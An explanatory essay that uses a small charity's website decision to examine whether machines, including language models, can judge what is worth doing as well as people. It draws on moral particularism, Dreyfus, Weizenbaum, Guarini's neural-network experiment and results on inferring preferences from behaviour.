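# Can machines judge what is worth doing better than humans, when the answer depends on the situation?

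## What the question means and what would count as an answer

A value judgement is a judgement that something is good, bad, appropriate or worth doing, whereas a judgement of fact is about how things are, were or will be. Value judgements depend heavily on context, meaning the facts about a situation, its people and its history that affect what is worth doing. People often lack some of that context or have not settled what they want, so they disagree with one another and doubt their own conclusions. Many people now put questions about what is worth doing to language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer using what they learned and the text they are given. Whether these systems judge what is worth doing worse than people, about as well, or better is partly a philosophical question and partly one that experiments can address.

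### A small charity and its website

Suppose a charity runs a weekly lunch club for older people in a small town. It has five trustees (the volunteers legally responsible for it), no staff and a grant of £6,000. Should it spend the grant on a new website?

Nobody could tell whether a lunch club should pay for a new website without knowing more about the club. Suppose its present site does not work on phones and cannot take donations, so a new one looks worth the money. But nearly all the guests are over eighty, do not use the internet and heard of the club from a neighbour or a doctor, so the money might do more if the trustees spent it on leaflets and lifts to the hall. Then a trustee points out that the guests' adult children, often living in another city, are usually the ones who look for a lunch club, and that they search online, so the website looks worthwhile again. Finally, the treasurer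 finds the funder's letter and learns that the money was given for kitchen equipment.

The letter overrides everything before it. In *Restricted vs. unrestricted funds*, Tower Hamlets Council in London tells local community groups that they must spend money received for something specific on that thing. OSCR (2016), the Scottish charity regulator, allows one exception. A charity may move such money to another project if the funder gives permission, so an email granting that permission could reopen the question.

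*Decision-making for charity trustees*, guidance from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, lists factors that trustees may need to consider, including the charity's purposes, the costs and risks of every option (including doing nothing), the effect on the people it serves, its reputation, and the cost of reversing the decision later. The relevance of each factor varies from one decision to the next, so trustees can't apply the list as a formula. The Commission gives the example of a charity that plans to sell land to a developer, which local people oppose on environmental grounds. The charity has no environmental purpose, but the objection could still be relevant because it may damage the charity's reputation and, with it, local support. The trustees have to decide whether it counts. The same fact can also favour an option in one case and count against it in another.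 A low price is usually a reason to choose a web designer, but it may be a reason to avoid one who is about to go out of business. Particularism is the view that reasons in general behave this way.

### Means, aims and worth

"Should we buy the website?" runs together three questions that call for different kinds of knowledge.

One question is how best to achieve an agreed aim. Suppose the trustees agree that they want more isolated older people at the table next year. To decide whether £6,000 would do more for that aim if spent on a website or on leaflets and lifts, they mostly need to forecast the effects of each.

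Trustees seldom agree so neatly, and this raises the question of aims, or what the people concerned want. All five may say that they want to "reach more people", but one means filling the hall, another means reaching the three or four loneliest people in the town, who would never come unprompted, and the treasurer means finding donors. Under the Charity Commission's *Charity purposes and rules*, a charity may spend its funds only on the purposes set out in its governing document. But a purpose such as relieving isolation among older people fits all three readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes this kind of vagueness as common. People want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear what either requires, and they have to specify such ends before they can work out the means. In doing so, the trustees partly discover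 what they want and may partly invent it, since they may form a definite view of whom they want to reach only by arguing about the website.

The same question arises whenever someone gives an AI system a task. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals. Someone who asks for a fix to one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices.

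Even a machine that knew exactly what people want would still have to judge whether their aims are worth having. The trustees might want to keep the club open mainly because they enjoy running it, while a church hall two streets away serves the same guests better. The philosopher Iason Gabriel notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people's intentions may be faulty even when they express them clearly. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) extends the point to instructions and preferences, which can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that preferences may also be adaptive, meaning that people adjust them to what they expect to get. A widower who tells the club that he prefers to eat alone may really prefer it, or he may have stopped hoping for company.

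Philosophers disagree about whether reason can help decide what is worth doing. David Hume held that reason serves the passions, and that it can find means to our ends but cannot criticise the ends. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, likewise called reason "wholly instrumental" in a 1983 book that Smus quotes. If they are right, a machine that reasons better than people has an advantage only in finding means, and perhaps in finding out what people's ends are.

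The main objection is that an end with nothing to recommend it does not seem to justify anything. If merely having an end gave a person reason to pursue it, a trustee who resolved to own the most elaborate website in the county would have a reason to buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many find this implausible. The rule "take the means to your ends" then appears to depend on some independent standard for ends. One reply is that the rule requires only coherence, so the trustee must either buy the website or give up the wish. That avoids the implausible result but leaves open which the trustee should do.

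### The two claims

The first of the two claims examined here is that unclear goals and values limit machines as they limit people. If five trustees have not settled what they mean by reaching more people, then on this view no machine can work out for them whether a website would achieve it. The weaker reading of the claim is that unclear aims limit a machine to some degree, and the stronger is that they limit it as much as they would a person in the same position. Suppose a machine read ten years of minutes and identified an aim that all five trustees recognised as their own, when a capable person with the same minutes could not. That would count against the stronger reading but not the weaker one.

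The second claim is that people and machines with the same context would judge about equally well on typical tasks. Testing it requires an equal-context comparison, in which both receive the same information before they judge. Everyday experience rarely provides one. For example, a treasurer who finds a chatbot's advice naive may remember that the last web designer disappeared with the deposit, but may never have told the chatbot. Such private information, which only one judge has, improves the treasurer's verdict but doesn't show that the treasurer is the better judge.

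Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose unclear aims do stop everyone, human or machine. One judge might still forecast far more accurately on decisions where the trustees agree about the aim, or notice a funder's condition that the other overlooks, so the first claim would hold and the second would fail. Now suppose aims are clear enough on typical tasks for people and machines to do equally well. A machine might still get further than people on less typical tasks, where aims are murky, for instance because it can patiently put the same questions to every trustee and has no friend in the web design business. The second claim would then hold, and the first would fail on its stronger reading.

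Much therefore depends on what "the same context" means in practice, because people and language models get context in different ways. A model's training text, most of which people wrote, gives it broad knowledge of charities, grant letters and the price of websites, but usually nothing about this particular lunch club. It gets the rest with the task, from the standing instructions of the business that deploys it (the system prompt), the user's message, any documents the user shares, and whatever it retrieves by searching or running other software. A trustee draws on a lifetime of dealing with people, years in the town, and experience of serving the soup and noticing who has stopped coming. Most of this is not written down anywhere. The trustee can also phone the funder or take another day to decide.

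Askell and colleagues give this difference as a reason why a Claude model should hesitate to act on its own when it finds apparent evidence of wrongdoing. A human employee with the same evidence would often know more about the wider situation, whereas the model cannot always check claims, gather more information, take time to reflect or consult trusted colleagues. They say the model should be cautious because of its situation, not because its reasoning is inherently worse than a human's. This is close to the second claim, but it comes from the model's developer, as a premise of their guidance that the document does not test. An equal-context comparison would remove the difference by giving both judges the same folder, but it would also stop the trustee from ringing the funder, so the trustee would not be judging in the way people usually do.

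### Four standards of correctness

Finding out who judges better requires a standard of correctness. The four main candidates are agreement with people, a later outcome, a written norm and the quality of the reasons. A single decision can meet some of these standards and fail others. Say the funder agrees to the change and the trustees buy the website. The guests' families approve, the purchase breaks no rule, and the minutes record a careful discussion, but after a year the site has brought in only one new guest. The decision was poor judged by its outcome, but good by the other three standards.

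Agreement with people is the easiest to measure, because a researcher need only collect people's verdicts and count how often the machine's match. It is a fairly good test of whether a machine understands people's aims. If a machine describes what the trustees want and they recognise the description, that is strong evidence that it is right, although people can be mistaken even about their own aims. Agreement is a poor test of whether a machine can judge what is worth doing, because a machine scored against a majority cannot do better than that majority. Every departure counts as an error, even where the majority was wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with mathematics, where being able to predict how people will answer a question is different from being able to do the mathematics. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) points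 out that where reasonable people may reasonably disagree, there is often no single correct answer to match.

People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person and a model that both judge an act wrong, the person because it breaks a trust and the model because it is disrespectful. The two may disagree on the next case. Replacing the majority with experts helps only if someone can tell who the experts are. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, a guest on the Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *Are there moral experts?*, holds that moral expertise is in principle no more suspect than other expertise, but that identifying the people who have it presents special difficulties.

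A later outcome can check a judgement independently of what anyone thought at the time, just as waiting to see whether it rains checks a weather forecast. Such outcomes give a machine its clearest opportunity to show that it knew better than the people involved. However, a single outcome reflects luck as well as judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a case from Judith Thomson in which a person enters a dark office and flips the light switch, which, through coincidences nobody could have anticipated, causes a dangerous flash in the house next door. Given all the facts, there was a compelling reason to leave the switch alone, but flipping it was perfectly rational given the evidence available. The Charity Commission likewise judges trustees by what they could reasonably have known, even if the decision goes wrong.

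Averaging over many decisions removes much of the luck, which helps somewhat when assessing doctors or judges but very little with a charity that buys one website in ten years. Also, nobody will ever see what the leaflets and lifts would have achieved. Somebody also has to choose which outcome to count. One trustee defines success as the number of guests and another as the relief of loneliness, so an outcome can settle an argument about means only after people have settled the aim.

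Verdicts are firmest where a written norm applies. Trustees who spent the kitchen money on a website without asking would have acted wrongly, and anyone could confirm it from the letter. A judge who notices the condition has done better on that point than one who misses it. Askell and colleagues set norms of this kind for Claude, listing a few things it must never do, but they leave most other matters to its judgement because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. Charity law also leaves room for judgement. The Charity Commission requires a decision within the range that a reasonable body of trustees could make, and does not advise trustees on whether a decision is right or wrong. It accepts that more than one option could be in a charity's best interests, and its *Making decisions at a charity* states that a different group of people could properly reach a different decision. With the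 funder's permission, the website and the leaflets would both be acceptable. They might even be on a par, Ruth Chang's term for two options that people can compare although neither is better and they are not equally good. Complying with a norm also does not show that the norm was a good one.

Assessors can instead examine how a judge reached the verdict. They can check whether the trustees noticed the funder's condition, and whether they saw that they needed to ask who looks for lunch clubs and then asked. When the Charity Commission takes up a concern about a decision, it always looks at how the trustees made it and only sometimes at the decision itself. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, covers both what a model decides and how it gets there. Such tests rest on a distinction that *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws between moral performance,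 which is the production of acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. The distinction matters to the question of who knows better because a judge who sees why the website is worth buying should also see when a new fact changes the answer, while one who has only picked up the usual verdict may repeat it. This standard also allows for reasonable disagreement, since two trustees can vote differently and both reason well.

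Judging an answer by the reasons given for it is difficult because someone has to decide which considerations matter and how much. That is a further value judgement, open to the same disputes as the original one. The stated reasons may also have played little part in the decision. Machidon and colleagues treat a model's stated rationale as something people can inspect and contest, but not as evidence of the process that produced the answer. Some of the same caution applies to the reasons people record, such as those in the minutes of a trustees' meeting.

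## Whether judgement that cannot be reduced to rules can be learned by a machine

The lunch club's trustees had a list of factors from their regulator and still had to decide how much each one mattered. Some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded from situations like this that machines cannot judge what is worth doing. Combining several authors' points gives the following argument. What is worth doing depends on the situation, so the same fact can favour an option in one case and count against it in another. Therefore, no finite set of rules can determine in advance what is worth doing in every case. Since a machine can only follow rules, it will sometimes go wrong where a good human judge would not.

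Hardly anyone disputes that what is worth doing depends on the situation. In a review of Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* that shares the book's title, Chappell (2005) calls it folk advice that circumstances alter cases, and says that particularism must amount to more than that. It is harder to defend the next two inferences, that rules fail because context matters and that machines fail because rules do. Other critics of AI are less concerned with rules and hold that a judge needs a body, or something to lose.

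### Reasons that reverse

Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, gives a non-moral example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you believe that a drug is making blue things look red to you and red things look blue. Then the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Dancy stresses that it is no longer any reason at all to believe that the thing is red, rather than a reason that has been outweighed.

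Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but a torturer's sweaty brow gives nobody a reason to wipe it. Dancy calls this variability the holism of reasons.

If holism is true, one simple kind of machine does fail, namely a program that gives each fact a fixed weight. Suppose a drug makes red things look blue and blue things look red. Let L be 1 if a thing looks red and −1 if it looks blue, and let D be 1 if you have taken the drug and 0 if you have not. The program computes aL + bD + c and answers "red" when the total is above zero. No choice of weights gets all four combinations right. Without the drug, a red-looking thing must score higher than a blue-looking one, so a must be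 positive. With the drug, it must score lower, so a must be negative.

But the formula L × (1 − 2D) gets all four right. It is a short rule that any computer can run, and it lets the significance of the appearance reverse. Holism is therefore compatible with rules, as Dancy's critics have argued in more general terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports their reading of Immanuel Kant, in which a principle determines how the significance of happiness varies. On this reading, a person's happiness counts in favour of an action when the moral law permits both that happiness and the way of getting it, and otherwise counts for nothing.

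Dancy replies that such rules tend to keep growing. A promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless the act is immoral, or someone extracted the promise by threats, and so on with no obvious end. He allows that critics may eventually run out of counter-examples, leaving a very complex list of conditions. But that list would not be a reason to do anything, since the fact that nobody threatened you is not a reason to keep your word. The list would only guarantee that it contained a reason.

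The philosopher Marcello Guarini calls a list of conditions "surveyable" if a person could use it as a premise in practical reasoning. A list of ten thousand conditions would be useless to trustees in a meeting, but a computer could store and check it in an instant. Particularism is therefore a problem for machines only if no finite list would be enough, and then only for machines that work from a list.

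### What a good judge sees

McDowell (1979) argued for that stronger conclusion in *Virtue and Reason*. If a kind person tried to write down everything that kindness requires, he held, then however careful the list, applying it mechanically would sooner or later seem wrong to that same person. This could happen without a change of mind, because the list never contained everything the person knew. A good person relies instead on a trained way of perceiving, and is, in McDowell's words as quoted in the encyclopedia, "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". At the lunch club, one volunteer sees a man eating quickly in a corner, while another sees that he wants company and is too proud to ask for it, and need not have consulted any principle to see this.

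Someone who just sees the answer may still be following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people also hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, and grammar may well follow rules that they cannot state. McDowell took a deeper argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008, and insists that this is continuing in the same way. The teacher can offer another rule for interpreting the original instruction, but the pupil may misapply that one too, because no rule determines how it is to be applied. People apply rules in the same way because they share a training and respond alike to it.

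This argument counts against machines only if they lack whatever keeps people applying concepts in the same way. As the encyclopedia notes, it would also make particularism true wherever people apply concepts or reason at all, which is more than its users want to prove. If it showed that machines cannot recognise kindness, it would also show that they cannot add, but pocket calculators add very well. Even if a calculator only displays marks that people then read as sums, as someone might reply, the treasurer can still rely on the total.

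### Relevance and involvement

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began to criticise AI research in the 1960s, asked how a machine would find the facts that matter. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he accepted that a program given the usual facts about a horse's age, jockey and past performance might bet better than an average human tipster. But a race may depend on something nobody thought to list, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. Human tipsters don't know everything either, but they recognise the importance of such a fact when they come across it. To make a machine do the same, a programmer would have to supply facts about allergies and quarrels, then rules about when these affect races. Those rules would apply only in some circumstances, and the machine would need more rules to recognise them.

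Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are always involved in a situation and don't have to search it for the relevant facts. They have bodies, needs and things to do, so they already see what is around them as helping or hindering them. A volunteer carrying a full pan of soup notices the walking stick on the floor without first checking everything else in the hall.

This argument assumes that a machine must get its sense of relevance from explicit facts and rules, as most AI programs did in 1972, and that only a body and needs of one's own could supply that sense in any other way. Language models cast doubt on both assumptions. They learn from text by people who had bodies and needs, and who tended to write about what mattered to them. A current model can connect the jockey's quarrel in a news report with the race, although no programmer gave it a rule about quarrels. Experiments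 that bury such details can test whether it would still make the connection if the quarrel took up one line of a long file.

Part of what Dreyfus described is access to information. A tipster who spends mornings at the stables hears a quarrel that one reading the form guide at home misses. This is a real advantage of having a body and being there, but it would also give one human tipster an edge over another with equally good judgement.

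### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to machine judgement on moral grounds. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He later wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). To Weizenbaum, calculation meant working out an answer by a fixed procedure, while judgement draws on what people learn from living as human beings among others, some of which nobody can put into words. He asked whether a computer could ever understand a shy young man's invitation to dinner as an expression of his longing for love.

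John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once asked Weizenbaum what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was that there is nothing. Weizenbaum thought the question was the wrong one to ask. He granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some of these might even be correct. But he held that people ought not to give computers such work, because computers would decide on grounds that no human being should accept.

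Weizenbaum's argument assumes that certain decisions should come only from someone who shares the human condition of the people affected. Someone could accept this and still believe that the machine would make fewer mistakes. The argument is weaker as a claim about knowledge, because language models are trained on many novels about the longing of shy young men.

### Learning from examples

Meanwhile, philosophers had begun to dispute whether the good judge's knowledge lacks a pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from how verdicts change as facts come in. Someone learns that an action involved breaking a promise and thinks it wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and think it right, but later learn that many more people died as a result, and think it wrong again. Each fact that changes the verdict could be stated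 without value words.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith then ask how anyone learns a word such as "right". A child hears people call a limited number of actions right, then applies the word to new actions, and other speakers mostly agree. If right actions had nothing in common except that people call them right, the child would have no basis for applying the word to new ones. So there must be a pattern in the facts, and anyone who has learned the word has picked up that pattern, whether or not they can state it.

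Some particularists hold that the actions a moral word applies to have no natural feature in common, a position set out in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013). Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that words apply to things because of how those things are. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that descriptions do seem unable to fully capture how value words apply, but for general reasons that are not specific to value. If that is right, a learner that can handle the looseness of ordinary words should not face a wholly new obstacle with "kind" or "worthwhile".

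The learning argument does not require the learner to be human. If a child can learn from a limited number of examples, a machine might find the pattern too, but this is not guaranteed, because any finite set of examples fits many patterns. A child who hears "kind" used of presents, visits and lifts to the hospital could conclude that kindness means spending money or using petrol. Children rarely make such mistakes, but a machine might lack whatever prevents them.

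Dancy (1999) had already answered a charge of this sort in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* He accepts that people acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a believer in principles can allow. His encyclopedia entry compares a moral concept with the word "and". Speakers understand "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder", and the "And what do you think you are doing?" said to a child found downstairs in the middle of the night. They know a range of things that "and" can do, but cannot derive them all from a central meaning, because there isn't one. Dancy says that experience similarly teaches people what sort of difference cruelty or a promise can make. If a feature mattered before, they have reason to think it might matter here and to check whether it does, but they can't conclude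 from past cases alone that it must.

According to Guarini, Dancy, a leading opponent of moral rules, suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn such judgement without extracting principles. These programs adjust the strengths of many internal connections until their outputs fit a set of examples. Language models are very large neural networks. Neural networks do follow rules, such as the formula for adjusting the connections, but Guarini points out that these are not moral rules. The premise that a machine can only follow rules confuses the two kinds. It is true of the rules of computation, but the argument works only if it is true of rules about what is worth doing.

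In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland argues that human moral skill does not depend on following rules. He describes an aunt who lost all language after a stroke and, on his account, could no longer understand a single rule, but who still comforted tearful children and shared out pastries fairly. He compares moral skill with basketball and chess, in which experts cannot tell a novice how to be an expert. Human chess masters could not play by working through a trillion sequences of moves, yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by applying explicit rules at enormous speed. A machine that only follows rules may therefore still be able to do what people do without them.

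Guarini ran a small test of Dancy's suggestion by training a network to classify cases in which Jack or Jill kills someone or allows someone to die as permissible or impermissible. Each case was a series of phrases, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases with verdicts attached and tested it on 267 others, without giving it moral rules or information about which cases were alike. In four of the training cases, someone escaped an imposed burden by letting another person die, and these were labelled permissible. In four others, someone killed to escape a burden, and these were labelled impermissible. The test set contained 33 new cases of each kind, and the network gave the matching verdict in every one. It also classified the bare statement that Jack kills Jill as impermissible, although it had not been trained on any case without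 a motive or consequence.

Guarini then looked at how the network had arranged the cases internally. In general, killing and revenge moved a case towards the impermissible side, and self-defence and relief from extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side. Killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's final answer was "impermissible". Guarini attributes this to a change in each feature's weight between the internal stage and the output, while its direction stayed the same. On this reading, the network had learned something like unstated principles, so it did not support Dancy's view that judgement needs no principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises a related doubt about whether Dancy's view can explain why some cases strike people as more alike than others.

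The experiment is tiny by current standards, and Guarini chose the features and supplied the verdicts. A network trained on cases with few reversals has little chance to learn them. The network also started with the relevant facts already picked out, which Dreyfus thought was the hardest part of the work. Guarini (2013) acknowledges in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* that such a network cannot state reasons to itself or to anyone else. Even so, the experiment counts against the blanket claim that machines need moral rules before they can apply moral words to new cases. Language models provide a far larger test, and experiments on everyday norms have compared their verdicts directly with people's.

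In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that neural networks need no explicit rules, but objected that they may generalise from their examples in ways that no person would. He retold a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees but had actually learned to detect differences in lighting. He argued that a machine would generalise as people do only if it had similar needs, desires and emotions, and a similar body that moves and gets hurt. As a general prediction about performance, this has done badly, since language models with no body extend a great many human concepts to new cases much as people do. It remains a sensible warning about unusual cases, where people may not notice that a machine is relying on an irrelevant feature such as lighting.

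### Predicting words and having a stake

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, restate several of these objections for language models. They accept that the models' answers often match people's, but deny that the models judge. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. They describe this as a random walk on a graph whose links are weighted by these probabilities. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a scene to weighing values, and argue that the model does something different in kind at every stage. For example, they argue that the model only estimates which words are likely to follow and doesn't commit to a verdict out of concern for the outcome, as a person does.

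Some of their claims concern accuracy. They say that a model reading a transcript may take sarcasm as sincere or miss a threat, that models do much worse on unfamiliar causal questions, and that models cannot detect gaps in their own knowledge. Experiments can test these claims, and the results may differ from one generation of models to the next. The transcript example is also an unequal comparison, because the person in it hears the tone of voice and sees the faces. An equal-context comparison would give that person only the transcript.

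Their main thesis concerns whether a model's judgement is its own, and whether people who accept it have done any judging themselves. They coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and they state that it does not depend on error rates and persists even when a system is accurate. The thesis is therefore not a reason to expect mistakes.

A critic could still argue that a system that merely continues familiar patterns should fail when those patterns break, for instance when a fact that usually favours an option counts against it. That is a reasonable expectation, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose testing whether a model's conclusions hold up when the usual correlations fail, and whether it asks for missing information or declines to answer when it should. But these are tests of what a model does, so a model that passed them would judge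 accurately by any practical measure, even if its critics still called the process prediction.

The description "it only predicts words" also leaves open how the model makes its predictions. Guarini's network outputs a single number, but internally it grouped cases by the features that counted for and against them. Similarly, a model predicting the next line of the lunch club's minutes, just after the treasurer has read out the funder's letter, will predict better if something in it registers that the letter rules out the website. A careful human writer could also be described as taking a random walk, since there is some probability that the writer will put down each possible next word, whether or not the writer has thought about the matter.

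Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that human judgement depends partly on having a stake in the outcome, since a person's mistakes can damage their relationships, livelihood and sense of who they are, while a model loses nothing when it errs. A trustee who will face the guests next Tuesday has a motive to take care. But a stake can also spoil judgement, which is why courts disqualify judges who stand to gain from a case. The trustees who most enjoy running the club may be the last to notice that the church hall does it better. Some stakes therefore improve accuracy and others reduce it, and a machine may be careful because of its training without having anything to lose.

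Having a stake makes a clearer difference to responsibility. If the website fails, the funder and the guests can ask the trustees to explain themselves, and can replace them. They cannot hold a chatbot to account in that way. This concern, which is close to Weizenbaum's, is a reason for trustees to understand the grounds for a recommendation before they vote for it, even if the machine that made it is always right.

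### Any judge, and machines in particular

If we set aside machines that follow explicit rules, much of the argument from context applies to people too. They also learn from a limited number of examples, and none of them can prove that the next case will not be an exception. If McDowell is right, nobody can certify a judge, whether a new trustee or a language model, by reading the judge's stated rules. The only way to find out whether the judge is reliable is to test it on cases, including some in which a fact that usually favours one answer favours the opposite one.

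The arguments support narrower conclusions about machines specifically. A program that gives every fact a fixed weight will fail when a fact that favours an action in one situation counts against it in another. A machine also won't know details it didn't observe, such as who sat alone at a lunch, unless somebody tells it. A machine that learned differently from people may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, so a good record on ordinary cases is weaker evidence of how it will handle unusual ones than the same record would be for a person. These limits don't imply that a trained machine must judge worse overall than a person with the same information.

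Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument about learning also relies on the fact that people who have learned a word mostly agree when they apply it to new cases. That agreement may be missing when aims are unclear. If five trustees know all the same facts and still disagree about what is worth doing, their past decisions may contain no single pattern to learn. A machine trained on the minutes of their meetings could work out what each trustee tends to favour, as an observant new trustee might, but neither could work out from the examples alone whose view to adopt.

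## Whether there is a right answer to know when goals are unclear or values conflict

A machine can judge better than a person what is worth doing only if the question has a right answer. The question that divides the trustees may have an answer that none of them has found, or it may have no answer. Which is true depends largely on where the ambiguity comes from. Whoever gave the instruction may have left something out, or people may have preferences that their behaviour does not reveal. The options may also be so different that none is determinately best, even to someone who knows everything about them.

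### Instructions that leave things out

Suppose the trustees tell an AI agent to find the cheapest web designer. They don't say that the designer should still be in business next year, or that people with poor eyesight should be able to read the site, because they didn't think of either. If someone had asked, they would have answered at once. So there is a fact about what they meant, and anyone who fills the gap correctly knows that fact.

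In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) discusses two systems whose designers filled such gaps badly. Amazon developed recruitment software to find the best applicants. Its criterion was resemblance to people the company had already hired successfully. Most of them were men, so the software marked down applications that mentioned, for example, captaining a women's chess club. An American health-care algorithm was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted their medical costs instead. Black patients tend to receive less care until they are much sicker, so their costs made them look healthier than they were, and the algorithm missed more than half of those it should have found.

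Chang concludes that stand-ins such as cost or past hiring, which can be described without value words, will never track a value across a wide range of circumstances. She wants AI systems to work from value judgements, such as a reliable colleague's opinion that a candidate is productive. Both of her examples are systems that predicted one quantity and could not ask what their designers had in mind. A language model receives its instructions in words, has learned from text full of value judgements, and can ask what the user means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that start out uncertain about people's goals and learn more by observing people and asking them questions. Chang objects that such a machine will at some point treat its learning as complete, perhaps wrongly, and that even a simple request has more unstated restrictions than anyone could list.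 However, a human assistant can also stop learning too early and also has to act on requests whose restrictions are not all stated.

A machine could well be better than a person at filling in what an instruction omits. It may have read thousands of complaints about web designers, and it can ask dull questions without embarrassment. A volunteer who has known the trustees for years has private information that may matter more. But sometimes the trustees, when asked what they meant by "cheapest", realise that they had not decided, so there is no missing detail for anyone to recover.

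### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

When people cannot say what they want, an observer might try to work it out from what they do. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, and AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals by watching them act. But people make mistakes, so a choice reflects both what they want and their errors in pursuing it.

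Suppose a volunteer at the lunch club takes cake when it is on the table, but chooses fruit when the volunteers order together a week ahead. Here are two explanations, with made-up numbers for how much the volunteer values each food.

| | Prefers fruit but gives in to temptation | Prefers cake but worries about appearances |
|---|---|---|
| True value of cake | 1 | 2 |
| True value of fruit | 2 | 1 |
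| Error | Adds 2 to cake when it is on the table | Adds 2 to fruit when ordering with others |
| At the table | Cake 3, fruit 2: takes cake | Cake 2, fruit 1: takes cake |
| Ordering ahead | Cake 1, fruit 2: orders fruit | Cake 2, fruit 3: orders fruit |

Both explanations fit everything the volunteer did, but a machine trying to give the volunteer what they really want should bring fruit if one is true and cake if the other is. Watching what the volunteer orders when alone may not settle which is true. If the volunteer still orders fruit, the explanation about appearances fails as it stands, but someone could repair it by supposing that the volunteer feels guilty even in private.

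Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any preferences. They represent preferences as a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A "planner" p stands for everything that turns preferences into behaviour, including the person's errors. Applying p to R gives a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. For any R, some planner produces π, even if it is only one that ignores R and always outputs π.

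One especially awkward family of rival explanations reverses both the goals and the planner. Suppose a planner p, given the reward function R, produces the observed behavior π. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. So someone who pursues their goals fairly competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them in an equally backward way.

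Scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that preferring shorter programs does not help. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds very little to the program. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they always want to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer because it must specify many errors and their sizes. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent one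 in which the sensible explanation is shortest.

People nevertheless guess one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as well, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake. The first of the two claims, that unclear aims limit people and machines alike, is correct on this point. Economists who compare decision-makers also have to make such assumptions before they can call a choice an error.

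Even if the volunteer said, "I wish I hadn't eaten that cake," this wouldn't prove what they wanted, because speech is also behaviour and the theorem allows for a person who reliably says the reverse of what they want. Listeners take the remark as a sign of regret because they assume that people are mostly sincere. A language model trained on novels, letters and advice columns can learn this assumption and many others like it, though neither the model nor the volunteer's friends can prove that they are correct.

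Looking inside the decision-maker may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and think she will probably win because her cards are good. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and think she will lose because he seems confident. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what the parts of the code stood for could read it and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human brain, working out what the parts stand for is most of the problem.

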